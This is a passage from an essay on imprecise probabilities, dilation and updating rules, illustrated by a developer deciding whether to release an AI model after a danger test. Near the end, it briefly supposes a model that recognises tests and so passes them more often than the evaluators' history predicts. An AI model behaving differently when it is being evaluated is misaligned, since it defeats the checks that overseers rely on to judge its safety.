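A small change to the two urns has the same effect. Suppose the urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. The bet is still worth exactly 1 before anyone learns which urn the coin selected. Afterwards, its expected payoff could be anything from −1 to 3, so someone who follows the maxmin rule declines it. Bradley and Steele calculate that this person would give up any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. They credit earlier examples of paying to avoid free evidence to several authors, including Kadane, Schervish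 and Seidenfeld in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), and note that these examples rely on dilation.

The later choice can even be a certain loss. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, use the fair coin and the uncertain event G from Stewart and Nielsen's example, in which G has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A bet wins $1 if G and heads both occur or neither does, and otherwise loses $1. The only alternative is to pay $0.50. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of exactly $0, so it is the better choice. After the toss, whether the coin lands heads or tails, the bet's lowest expected value is −$0.80, so a decision maker following the maxmin rule pays the $0.50.

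Good's result has other exceptions, some of which don't require a set of priors. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the argument assumes people are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Someone who doubts this can have good reason to refuse free and relevant information. The developer in the two-result test, however, knows exactly how it will update and that its updated range will lead it to abandon a plan it now prefers.

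The reversal depends on the choice rule as well as on the set. Pedersen and Wheeler compare the maxmin rule with E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one member of the set. After either result in the two-result test, release is best for some values of q and holding is best for others, so E-admissibility permits both. The developer may keep to its plan but does not have to. Pedersen and Wheeler add that this rule sometimes permits people to refuse free evidence but never requires them to. Philosophers disagree about whether such a refusal is irrational.

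### Two games against an adversary

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain the reversal by treating worst-case choice as a game against a bookie, whose outcome depends on when the bookie picks a distribution from the set. The bookie gains whatever the decision maker loses.

In what we will call the planning game, the bookie picks before the test, and the developer chooses after the result appears. In the later-choice game, the bookie also sees the result before he picks. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best advance plan is an equilibrium strategy in the planning game, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Updating prior by prior and then applying the maxmin rule is an equilibrium strategy in the later-choice game.

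In the two-result test, the bookie picks q. If he has to pick before the test, he can't make release a losing choice after both results, because any q that raises the danger after one result lowers it after the other. The developer earns 0.1 by always releasing, whatever q is. The bookie's best reply is q = 0.8, which makes the test worthless and keeps every other plan from earning more. If the bookie can wait for the result, he picks q = 1 after a clean one and q = 0.4 after a flag. Release is then a losing choice after either result, so the developer does best to hold.

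Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency. In each game the same strategy is right before and after the result, and a decision maker goes wrong only by planning for one game and playing the other. Free information can hurt the decision maker because, in the later-choice game, the bookie also learns the result and may be able to make better use of it.

This diagnosis doesn't settle which game fits the decision. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most people who guard against the worst case have no opponent and just don't know which distribution is right. If q is a fixed property of the models under test, its value is set before the result appears, so the planning game fits better. The later-choice game better describes a developer that must afterwards defend its decision to critics, who can choose the most damaging explanation of whichever result came up. Such a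 developer might reasonably care about the worst case after each result, even though no single explanation is the worst for both results.

### When the best plan ignores the evidence

Grünwald and Halpern also give a general condition under which at least one best advance plan ignores the observation. The condition is that, for every starting probability of an event that the set allows, some member of the set has that starting probability and makes the observation independent of the event. The two-result test meets this condition because the only starting probability of danger is 10 percent, and the result is independent of danger when q = 0.8.

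In their simplest example, a decision maker has to predict whether an event will happen. The event has a probability of exactly 2/3, and the decision maker will first see an observation that may be related to it in any way. The best advance plan is to predict that the event will happen regardless of the observation, which is right two times in three. But after any observation, the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, the best choice is then to pick a prediction by tossing a fair coin, which is right half the time. The decision maker knows before the observation that they will switch to the coin toss.

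But ignoring the evidence isn't always the best plan. Grünwald and Halpern's counterexample is a version of the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat, but nobody knows how he chooses when both hide goats. Always switching to the remaining closed door wins the car two times in three.

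If there is a tiny charge for switching, always switching is still the best advance plan, but neither ignoring the evidence nor updating on it leads to that plan. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened would stay with door 1, because all three doors started out equally likely and staying avoids the charge. A contestant who updates prior by prior finds that the probability of the car being behind door 1 ranges from 0 to 1/2. At 1/2 the charge makes switching slightly worse than staying, so under the worst-case rule this contestant chooses at random and switches only about half the time.

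### When the plan survives

A wide range doesn't by itself cause reversals. Suppose that only the starting probability of danger is ambiguous, while everyone agrees on the test's error rates. Any plan then releases a known share R of safe models and a known share R′ of dangerous ones. If releasing a safe model brings b and releasing a dangerous one costs c, the plan is worth

b(1 − p)R − cpR′.

A plan's expected payoff falls as the probability of danger, p, rises, or stays at zero if the plan never releases. Every plan therefore has its worst case at the upper probability of danger. After a result, the highest updated probability also comes from the highest starting probability, because the same error rates apply to every starting probability. The developer therefore plans and later chooses like someone whose only prior is the upper probability. Good's theorem applies to that person, so no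 reversal can occur.

The developer in the first section, whose range was 2 to 8 percent, was in this position and acted throughout as if the chance of danger were 8 percent. The argument also applies to several rounds with known error rates, because a series of tests amounts to one test with more possible results.

It does require that danger never makes an option more valuable. The alternative scoring from the first section breaks this condition because it counts holding back a safe model as a loss. Suppose this loss is 1, the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 8, and the other two outcomes are worth 0. The starting range is 1 to 50 percent, and everyone agrees that the test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones.

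Before the test, releasing only after a clean result has a worst case of −0.85, at p = 0.5. Never releasing has a worst case of −0.99, at p = 0.01, and the remaining plans are much worse. The developer therefore plans to release after a clean result. When it gets one, its range moves to between 0.2 and 18.2 percent. Releasing now has a worst case of −1.45 and holding has a worst case of about −1.00, so the developer holds. It reverses its plan even though the test's error rates are not in doubt, because it judges releasing at the top of the range and holding at the bottom.

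With the original payoffs, the decision maker reverses its plan only if it doubts the test itself, and the amount of doubt matters. The next table uses the two-result test again, with an exact 10 percent chance of danger, and varies the highest admissible value of q.

| Admissible values of q | Best plan before the test | Its worst case | Choices after the test | Worst case of those choices, judged beforehand |
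|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Release only after a clean result | 0.16 | Release after a clean result, hold after a flag | 0.16 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Always release | 0.10 | Release after a clean result, hold after a flag | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 1 | Always release | 0.10 | Hold after both | 0 |

In the first row everyone agrees that the test is informative and that a clean result is good news. The sensible plan is best, and the developer keeps to it. In the second row the test may be worthless but can't mislead, so it doesn't cause dilation. Reversal can happen even without dilation, since the developer still reverses half of its plan by holding after a flag, though it loses only 0.02 by doing so.

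Dilation doesn't always produce a reversal. The two-result test with q between 40 and 100 percent dilates the probability of danger whatever the payoffs are, but only a developer with a tolerance limit between 10 and 25 percent would reverse its plan. A developer with a limit of 30 percent would choose release before the test and after either result, and one with a limit of 5 percent would always hold. An evaluator can check for a reversal before running a test by comparing the developer's tolerance limit with the range of probabilities that each result would leave.

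Some sets of priors also prevent reversals whatever the payoffs are. Grünwald and Halpern prove that this is true of rectangular sets, in which every admissible probability for the test results can be combined with every admissible belief after each result. They also show that some sets that aren't rectangular prevent reversals. In their example, an event has probability 1 under one prior and 0 under the other, and both priors treat a fair coin toss as independent of it. The toss leaves the range unchanged, so the best choice stays the same. An observation that might be uninformative, but isn't known to be, can still reverse a plan.

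### Three requirements that conflict

The reversals reflect a more general conflict, which also appears with the urn from the first section. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a marble and will tell you whether it is yellow before you choose a bet. Each bet pays $90 if the marble's colour is one of those listed in the bet.

| Winning colours | Worst-case value before the draw | Worst-case value after learning "not yellow" |
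|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Blue | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $30 |
| Blue or yellow | $60 | $0 |

Suppose you have to choose between betting on red and betting on blue. Under the maxmin rule, you prefer red before the draw, because the chance of red is known to be 1/3 and there may be no blue marbles. Between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", you prefer "blue or yellow", which has a known chance of 2/3. These preferences show ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known chances.

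Then you learn that the marble isn't yellow. Dynamic consistency requires you to keep both preferences, favouring red in the first choice and blue in the second. Consequentialism requires you to consider only outcomes that are still possible. With yellow ruled out, both choices are between winning on red and winning on blue, so you must decide them the same way. No updating rule can meet both requirements here while keeping the original preferences.

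Someone with a single prior avoids the conflict because the payoff on yellow cannot affect which bet they prefer. This follows the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which changing a payoff that two options share when an event does not occur should not change the preference between them. Cheng (2021) notes in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* that maxmin preferences violate this principle. A maxmin decision maker's preference before the evidence arrives can therefore depend on what would have happened if the evidence had been different, but consequentialism forbids their later choice from depending on that.

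*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* applies the same structure to climate policy. A group of experts gives low climate sensitivity a probability of 1/3 but has no information about how to divide the rest between medium and high. The paper uses a demanding definition of dynamic consistency. After a result E, an option f must be at least as good as g exactly when "f if E occurs, otherwise g" was at least as good as g beforehand. This definition implies consequentialism, because if f and g have the same payoffs whenever E occurs, then "f if E occurs, otherwise g" is the same as g, so f and g must be equally good after E. Under the looser definition, which asks only that the best plan remain the best, a decision maker can keep its plan by letting payoffs that are no longer possible influence its choice.

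Ambiguity aversion, consequentialism and dynamic consistency conflict when the set of priors and the payoffs are unrestricted. All three can hold in particular cases, such as a release decision in which only the starting probability of danger is ambiguous. In other cases, at least one must fail. The maxmin rule with prior-by-prior updating satisfies ambiguity aversion and consequentialism but not dynamic consistency, so the developer in the two-result test withholds a model that it had planned to release.

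## Whether dilation shows that ranges are irrational

Some philosophers think dilation and the reversals it can cause discredit ranges, and that a rational person always has a single probability. Others think a wider range is the correct response to evidence whose meaning nobody knows. Most of their examples involve coins, but the disagreement also applies to the two-result test.

### White's coin puzzle

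The best-known objection comes from Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). Topey retells it in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Mark has no idea whether a claim, p, is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack paints a coin that Mark knows is fair, so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. Jack writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. Then Jack tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

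Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if p is true and tails if p is false, so he has to give heads and p the same probability. Before the toss, he gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2. If his ignorance about p requires a range, he gave p the whole range from 0 to 1, so at least one of the two assignments has to change.

Prior-by-prior updating changes the probability of heads. Take a member of Mark's set that gives p a probability of x. Under this member, p is true and the coin lands heads with probability x/2, and p is false and the coin lands tails with probability (1 − x)/2. In both cases "p" faces up, so the total probability of seeing "p" is 1/2, and

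P(heads | "p" faces up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If "not p" had faced up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. So whichever side Mark sees, he goes from a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads to total ignorance about it.

White objects that this violates Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. According to Briggs's *Distorted Reflection*, the principle is roughly that your present probability for a claim should equal the probability you expect to have later. Mark knows before the toss that he will end up with the range from 0 to 1 for heads, so by this principle he should already hold that range. But that is absurd, because he knows the coin is fair and the paint can't change that.

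Mark could instead narrow his range for p to 1/2 when the coin lands. He would do this whichever side faced up, so by the same principle he should have given p a probability of 1/2 from the start. White concludes that Mark's mistake was to give p a range. Topey notes that the argument works against any range for p, not only the widest one.

Reflection has well-known exceptions. For example, someone who expects to reason badly later shouldn't adopt their later beliefs now. Topey replies that Mark's case isn't an exception, since Mark loses no information and responds rationally to what he sees.

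For a single probability, the reflection principle follows from Bayes' rule, because the possible later values average back to the present one. A range has no such average, so anyone who applies reflection to ranges has to say what it requires. That is easy in White's puzzle, where the later range is the same either way. In the two-result test, the later range is 5.3 to 12.2 percent after a clean result and 0 to 25 percent after a flag. A natural extension of reflection is that if every possible later range includes some probability, the present range should include it too. Both later ranges include 12 percent, so by this rule the present range should as well, but the present chance of danger is exactly 10 percent. Any dilating test with finitely many results breaks the extended rule, so anyone who accepts the rule has to reject all such dilation.

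### Joyce's reply

James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), accepts that the probability of heads dilates but denies that Mark can know in advance what he will later believe. If a member of Mark's set starts at 0.9 for p, it ends at 0.9 for heads if "p" faces up and at 0.1 if "not p" does. Mark's range for heads will be the same in both cases, but different members will give the high and low values. Mark therefore has no single later state to adopt now.

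Each member satisfies reflection in the two-result test too. Only the ends of the range violate it, because they come from different members after different results.

Joyce also holds that the side facing up is relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Someone who was 90 percent sure of p and saw "p" facing up should become 90 percent sure of heads. Few people would find this strange, even though the coin is fair, because the inscription is evidence about how it landed. Mark gets the same evidence without knowing how confident to be in p, so he can't tell whether it supports heads or tails, or how strongly.

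Topey answers that Mark's two possible later states differ only in how he connects heads with p, which is a separate question from how confident he is in heads. In Topey's example, Mark is trying to remember who came to his party. He gives Amanda a probability of 0.3, and Becky and Carl 0.7 each. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or the same about Amanda and Carl. On Topey's figures, Mark will give Amanda 0.5 after either announcement, so he should move to 0.5 today, even though he doesn't know which friend Jill will link her to. (If the guests came independently and Jill chooses at random when both statements are true, the figure is about 0.43, because her promise is itself evidence. It is still the same after either announcement, which is all the example needs.)

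The example shows that people can apply reflection without knowing everything about their later beliefs. But Mark has a single prior in the example, so Bayes' rule guarantees the averaging that reflection describes. It doesn't guarantee this for the ends of a range, so the example doesn't settle the case that Joyce defends.

Topey's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose Mark's attitude to heads does depend on which side faces up. When "p" faces up, it matches his attitude to p, and when "not p" does, it matches his attitude to not-p. He learned nothing about p from the toss, so he already had these two attitudes before it. They must have differed even though he had no evidence either way, which Topey finds absurd.

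Someone defending Joyce could accept that the attitudes differ, since a member that gives p a probability of 0.9 gives not-p only 0.1. But for every member that favours p, another favours not-p to the same degree, so swapping the two claims would leave the set unchanged. This symmetry can represent that Mark's evidence favours neither claim. The reply requires treating an attitude as more than a range, and the urn example in the first section already gave a reason to do so.

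### Known independence and unknown dependence

Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. They first point out that if two events are independent under every member of the set, learning one leaves every member's probability of the other unchanged, so dilation can't occur. So when apparently unrelated events dilate each other, the set must allow some dependence between them. The later counterexamples to their theorem don't affect this point.

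They look for it in a variant of White's puzzle with two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias β towards heads. Somebody tosses both coins and tells you only whether they match. The tosses are independent, but if you hear "match", the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes β. The announcement is therefore independent of the fair coin only if β is exactly 1/2, and they agree with Joyce on this.

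But they also think you may treat the announcement as irrelevant to the fair coin, as White does. Irrelevance and independence are equivalent for a single prior, but they can differ for a set of priors. Pedersen and Wheeler give the example of a coin so thick that it lands on its edge 40 percent of the time. Heads and tails each have a 30 percent chance, and an announcer calls heads "black" and tails "white". When the coin lands on its edge, the announcer says one or the other, and you don't know how he chooses. Your range for "black" on the second toss is 30 to 70 percent whatever he says after the first. The announcements may still depend on each other, because he may be following a pattern.

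To keep the fair coin at 1/2 after "match", Pedersen and Wheeler need one set to answer how the fair coin landed and a differently constructed set to answer whether the coins match once you have seen the fair one. They present this to show that the theory can accommodate both intuitions, not as the correct model of the puzzle.

They also describe a betting test that the philosopher Clark Glymour suggested. Whenever the coins match, you guess how the fair coin landed, winning €1 if you are right and losing €1 if you are wrong. If you choose each guess by tossing another fair coin, you break even on average whatever β is, so ignoring the announcement costs nothing. But this guarantee depends on randomizing. If β is 0.2, someone who always guesses heads is right in only one match out of five and loses €0.60 per match on average. A developer can't protect itself by randomizing after a clean result,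 because releasing with any positive probability still has a negative worst case.

Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation improper when the set leaves out something the person knows about how the events are related, so an evaluator whose range widens should first check for such an omission. When the relation is unknown, as in Walley's two tosses, they consider the widening reasonable and treat it as a warning that the events may interact. They report that Walley regarded dilation as surprising but reasonable. The two-result test is like Walley's tosses because nobody knows whether dangerous models test clean more or less often than safe ones.

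### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against ranges without using dilation. Suppose your probability for some claim H runs from 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you bet A, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. After you accept or decline it, they offer you bet B, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will get both offers, and you learn nothing about H between them.

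Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a foreseeable mistake. Someone with a single probability p never has to make it, because at least one bet has positive expected value whatever p is. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 60 percent, and bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 40 percent. But with the range from 10 to 80 percent, the lowest expected values are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so someone who judges each bet separately by the maxmin rule refuses both. Elga argues that no satisfactory way of choosing with ranges solves the problem.

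The maxmin rule gives the right answer here if you look ahead and add up the payoffs. After accepting A, you would accept B too, because B turns a worst case of −$5 into a certain gain of $5. After refusing A, you would refuse B and end with nothing. So you accept A and then B.

Permissive rules such as E-admissibility have more trouble. After you refuse bet A, they also let you refuse bet B, because B is good under some members of the set and bad under others. A rule that forbade the second refusal would have to take A into account, even though A is no longer available and doesn't affect what B pays.

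Elga's critics mostly attack his assumptions about choice over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that these assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Pedersen and Wheeler object that Elga treats choosing a whole plan in advance as equivalent to choosing step by step, an equivalence that holds for a single probability but not for a set. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the right answer to Elga's bets, but also constructs a more elaborate puzzle that defenders of ranges will find harder to answer. The two bets therefore challenge rules for choosing with ranges more than the ranges themselves.

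### Refusing information

Economists have made a similar complaint about the behaviour that ranges produce. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that if ambiguity-averse choices are rational, then so is conduct that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

The urn with red, blue and yellow marbles illustrates both. Someone who would drop their earlier preference on learning that the marble is not yellow could have reason to avoid the news. If they would keep the preference, they are letting a prize they can no longer win influence the choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people who prefer known odds are misapplying a useful habit. In ordinary life, people are wary of bets because whoever offers one may have rigged it, and they stay wary in experiments where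 the bets are not rigged.

Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that refusing information reflects a trade-off. Information is still valuable under ambiguity, but so is commitment, and a person who can't commit to a plan may refuse information in order to keep to it. The two-result test fits this description, because the developer would have no reason to avoid the test if it could bind itself to its plan.

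People who assign single probabilities also pay for commitment, as when a smoker who is trying to quit pays to keep cigarettes out of the house. But a craving changes what the smoker wants, while the developer wants the same thing before and after the test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can therefore still ask why a developer whose goal hasn't changed should need protection from free information.

Other defenders of ranges question whether refusing information is always a fault. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* treats the issue as a conflict between the attractive claims that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs. Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that the first claim is a general principle of rationality, because the arguments for it depend on strong assumptions about a person's future preferences, beliefs and choices. They report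 that Seidenfeld accepts dilation and blames the maxmin rule for the refusal of free evidence.

One alternative they describe starts with E-admissibility and then uses the least informative member of the set to pick among the permitted options. A developer that follows this rule never refuses free evidence. But when members of the set disagree about whether to release or hold, the developer's choice depends on one member alone, so in those cases it acts much as if it had a single probability.

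### What "still 10 percent" assumes

By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger stays at 10 percent after a clean result only if q, a dangerous model's chance of testing clean, is 0.8. An evaluator who distrusts the wider range might keep the 10 percent on the grounds that nobody knows what a clean result means. But this amounts to claiming that dangerous models test clean as often as safe ones, at least on average. That claim is an added assumption unless the evaluator knows it is true, in which case the set should never have included the other values of q.

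The assumption looks harmless in White's puzzle because p and not-p are symmetrical for Mark, which makes 1/2 a natural value. The two-result test has no such symmetry around 0.8.

Defenders of single probabilities can avoid saying "still 10 percent" by putting a probability distribution over q and using its average in place of q in Bayes' rule. Each result then gives danger an exact probability, so there is no dilation. Good's theorem also applies, so the developer has no reason to avoid the test or abandon its plan.

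The answer depends on the distribution, however. Someone who knows nothing about q might treat all its values from 0.4 to 1 as equally likely. Someone else might do the same for all values of q to the tenth power, which is a dangerous model's chance of testing clean ten times in a row. The table compares these two evaluators with one who is certain that q is 0.8. It uses the payoffs from the previous section, which put the tolerance limit at 11.1 percent, and assumes that q stays the same from round to round.

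| Prior over q | Average q | Danger after a clean result | Danger after a flag | Danger after ten clean rounds | Best plan for one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.8 | 0.80 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | Always release |
| All values of q equally likely | 0.70 | 8.9% | 14.3% | 13.6% | Release only after a clean result |
| All chances of ten clean results in a row equally likely | 0.91 | 11.2% | 4.8% | 34.1% | Release only after a flag |

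The last two rows both come from treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, yet they lead to opposite plans. Ignorance about q doesn't determine which quantity to spread the probability over. An evaluator who uses a single prior therefore avoids dilation only by adding an opinion about how often dangerous models pass. For one test, the evaluator needs only the average of q, but for several rounds they need the whole distribution. In the second row, one clean result lowers the probability of danger but ten clean results raise it, because values of q near 1 become more probable as the clean record grows.

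### Whether the bearing of evidence can have a probability

A defender of single probabilities can reply that nobody has to rely on indifference. An evaluator who has studied these models will have some sense of how often a dangerous one would pass, and has to decide whether to release the model anyway. Releasing it after a clean result amounts to betting that the probability of danger is below 11.1 percent, so it seems more honest to state the probability.

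But a choice doesn't reveal a belief that precisely. A developer that can't say whether the probability is above or below 11.1 percent might delay releasing the model because it can reverse a delay but not a release. Someone forced to guess the average of q might say 0.7 and might have some reason for preferring it to 0.6. That doesn't mean the guess should replace every other value they find reasonable, especially if they can't tell whether their intuitions about such models are accurate.

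Forecasting records offer better support for single probabilities. People who give exact probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance, and the best do much better, even though their questions also look too unclear for precise answers. If they had reported only wide ranges, they might have lost useful information. Defenders of ranges can accept this and still question whether the skill carries over to AI risk. Forecasters learn from questions whose answers eventually become known, but an evaluator may never find out whether a model that passed its tests was dangerous.

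Ranges also involve arbitrary choices. An evaluator who can't justify a single value of q may not be able to justify limits of 0.4 and 1 either. Defenders reply that the limits are vague, and that a rough range still misrepresents the evaluator's opinion less than one exact figure. This is a reasonable defense of ranges as descriptions of belief, but it works less well for the maxmin rule, which bases the decision on the most extreme values. After a clean result, the developer with the payoffs above releases the model if the upper limit for q is 0.89 and holds it if the limit is 0.91.

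Permissive rules avoid this sensitivity but can allow too much, because a wide enough set will contain, for almost any option, a member that favours it. Some writers on altruism have argued on such grounds that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post sharing Elga's article, sets this argument aside because it depends on imprecise probabilities.

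The two sides differ less when there is direct evidence about q. Suppose evaluators had run the test on 200 models they already knew to be dangerous, and 140 tested clean. A single-probability evaluator would put q at about 0.7 and the probability of danger at 8.9 percent after a clean result and 14.3 percent after a flag. Someone who prefers ranges might use a 95 percent confidence interval for q, about 0.63 to 0.76. Their range for danger would then be 8.1 to 9.5 percent after a clean result and 11.8 to 16.9 percent after a flag. The test would no longer dilate, and both evaluators would release the model after a clean result and hold it after a flag.

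This agreement depends on the new model behaving like the 200 known ones. If it may be better than they were at recognising tests, the old pass rate doesn't determine its value of q, and the evaluators again have to decide whether they can responsibly assign a probability to what a clean result means.

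## The view that the updating rule should change

Someone who accepts ranges can still object to prior-by-prior updating because it keeps every prior that gave the observed result any chance, however small. It also uses only the result that occurred, although the developer chose its plan with both possible results in mind. Economists, statisticians and AI alignment researchers have proposed rules that change one of these features, and these rules give very different answers for the two-result test.

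In that test, the chance of danger starts at exactly 10 percent. Safe models test clean 80 percent of the time, and dangerous models test clean with an unknown probability q between 40 and 100 percent. With payoffs of 1 for releasing a safe model, −8 for releasing a dangerous one and 0 for holding, the tolerance limit is 11.1 percent. The developer plans to release the model whatever the result, but if it updates prior by prior, it holds after either result.

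### Keeping the priors that fit best

Maximum likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993, discards every prior except those that gave the observed result its highest probability. After a result E, it applies Bayes' rule only to

C*(E) = { P in C : P(E) ≥ P′(E) for every P′ in C }.

A clean result has probability 0.72 + 0.1q, which is highest at q = 1. A flag has probability 0.28 − 0.1q, which is highest at q = 0.4. The probability of danger is therefore a single number instead of a range, 12.2 percent after a clean result and 25 percent after a flag. Either result still raises the risk above the tolerance limit, so the developer abandons its plan as it did before.

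Cheng explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the rule as a kind of pessimism. After a clean result, the developer judges its options as if the best possible outcome would have followed a flag. It is disappointed to have missed that outcome, and its worst case is the prior that made that outcome least likely, q = 1.

Maximum likelihood updating does better than prior-by-prior updating over a long record. If 60 of 100 rounds come out clean, prior-by-prior updating leaves the probability of danger anywhere from 0 to 99.97 percent. Maximum likelihood updating uses q = 0.6, the value that fits the record best, and puts the probability at 99.97 percent.

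But updating on the best-fitting q can never lower the probability of danger below its initial 10 percent. At q = 0.8, a dangerous model is exactly as likely as a safe one to produce any given record, and the best-fitting q must make the record at least as likely as q = 0.8 does. After ten clean rounds, the probability of danger is 50.9 percent.

The rule can also discard priors on thin evidence. At q = 0.4 a clean result had a probability of 76 percent, compared with 82 percent at q = 1, and the rule drops q = 0.4 altogether because of this small difference. Moral (2013), in *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities*, gives an example with an urn of 10 red balls, 10 white ones and 20 that may each be red or black. Someone draws a ball and tells you it is red or white. Maximum likelihood updating then gives red a probability of 75 percent, which would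 be right if you had learned that all 20 uncertain balls were red, but you have only learned something about the ball that was drawn.

A gentler method keeps the priors and weights them. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, multiply each prior's weight by the probability it gave the result, then rescale the weights so that the largest is 1. If all values of q start with equal weight, a clean result leaves q = 0.4 with a weight of 0.93, and a flag leaves q = 1 with a weight of 0.75. One test hardly separates the priors, but a long record would reduce the weight of those that predict poorly nearly to zero.

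### Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and sure loss

Two older rules work directly with lower and upper probabilities. Dempster's rule divides one upper probability by another, and the geometric rule does the same with lower probabilities:

Dempster: up(A | E) = up(A and E) / up(E)

Geometric: low(A | E) = low(A and E) / low(E)

Each rule gets the other end of the range by applying its formula to "not A" and subtracting the answer from 1.

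Dempster's rule puts the probability of danger after a clean result at 0.10/0.82, or 12.2 percent, at both ends of the range. After a flag it gives 0.06/0.24, or 25 percent. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same answers, and Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the two rules agree for a wide class of sets of probabilities that includes this one. The geometric rule gives 0.04/0.76, or 5.3 percent, after a clean result and 0 percent after a flag, so it lowers the estimated risk whatever the test shows.

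The rules differ in how they count dangerous models whose test results the assumptions leave open. Suppose 100 models match the assumptions exactly. Of the 90 safe ones, 72 test clean and 18 are flagged. Of the 10 dangerous ones, 4 certainly test clean, because q is at least 0.4, and the other 6 could go either way. Dempster's rule counts these 6 under whichever result occurred, which gives 10 dangerous models among 82 clean ones or 6 among 24 flagged ones. The geometric rule leaves them out in both cases, which gives 4 dangerous models among 76 clean ones or none among 18 flagged ones.

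*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, by the statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng, calls these one-sided shifts sure loss. A test causes sure loss if every result leaves the whole range above the old one, or every result leaves it below. The name comes from betting. Before the test, a developer that follows Dempster's rule thinks a ticket paying $100 if the model is safe is worth $90, so it would buy one for $89.50. After either result, it thinks a ticket paying $100 if the model is dangerous is worth at least $12.20, so it would buy that one for $12. It has then spent $101.50 on two tickets that together pay exactly $100.

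The geometric rule leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is worth −10 instead of −8. Release without a test is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the developer's best plan is to hold. The tolerance limit is now 9.1 percent, and the risk under the geometric rule is either 5.3 percent or zero, depending on the test result. The developer therefore releases the model after either result, even though it would have held the model without the test.

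Gong and Meng trace such errors to assumptions that contradict each other. They use the puzzle of three condemned prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will be paroled. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two, B or C, who will die. If A will be paroled, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how he chooses. Dempster's rule raises A's chance of parole from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. For both results to be right, the guard would have to be certain to name B whenever he has a choice, and also certain to name C. Similarly, in the two-result test, the 12.2 percent figure requires q = 1 and the 25 percent figure requires q = 0.4.

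Gong and Meng make the same complaint about prior-by-prior updating, whose upper ends come from the same two values of q. Still, its range after each result includes the correct answer for every admissible q. They also prove that this rule cannot cause sure loss when the set is closed and convex. Some writers therefore regard it as the only coherent way to update a set.

Changing the rule doesn't reliably eliminate dilation either. In Gong and Meng's hypothetical poll, many voters skip questions, and the share supporting Clinton could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Learning which party a voter identifies with widens this range to 17 to 83 percent under prior-by-prior updating and to 29 to 71 percent under Dempster's rule, whichever party it is. The geometric rule narrows it to 33 to 67 percent. Gong and Meng prove that for observations with two possible results, if either Dempster's rule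 or the geometric rule dilates an event, the other narrows the event's range.

Dempster's rule has one advantage over prior-by-prior updating and the geometric rule, in that it can sometimes narrow a range that starts at 0 to 100 percent. The other two never narrow such a range after a result that has a positive probability under every prior. None of the three rules can both learn when starting from complete ignorance and avoid sure loss.

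How much sure loss matters depends on how the range is used. Gong and Meng note that two valid confidence intervals for the same quantity need not overlap, so for someone who treats the range as an estimate, dilation is a worse fault than sure loss. For someone who uses the range to set betting odds, sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only leads them to decline some bets. A developer that releases a model whenever the upper probability is below a limit is using its range to set betting odds, which counts against Dempster's rule and the geometric rule for that purpose.

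### Between the extremes

Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule includes both prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating as special cases. It applies Bayes' rule to every member of

C_α(E) = { αP + (1 − α)Q : P in C*(E), Q in C },

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 this is the whole set, and at α = 1 it is only the priors that fit best. Values in between shrink the set towards those priors.

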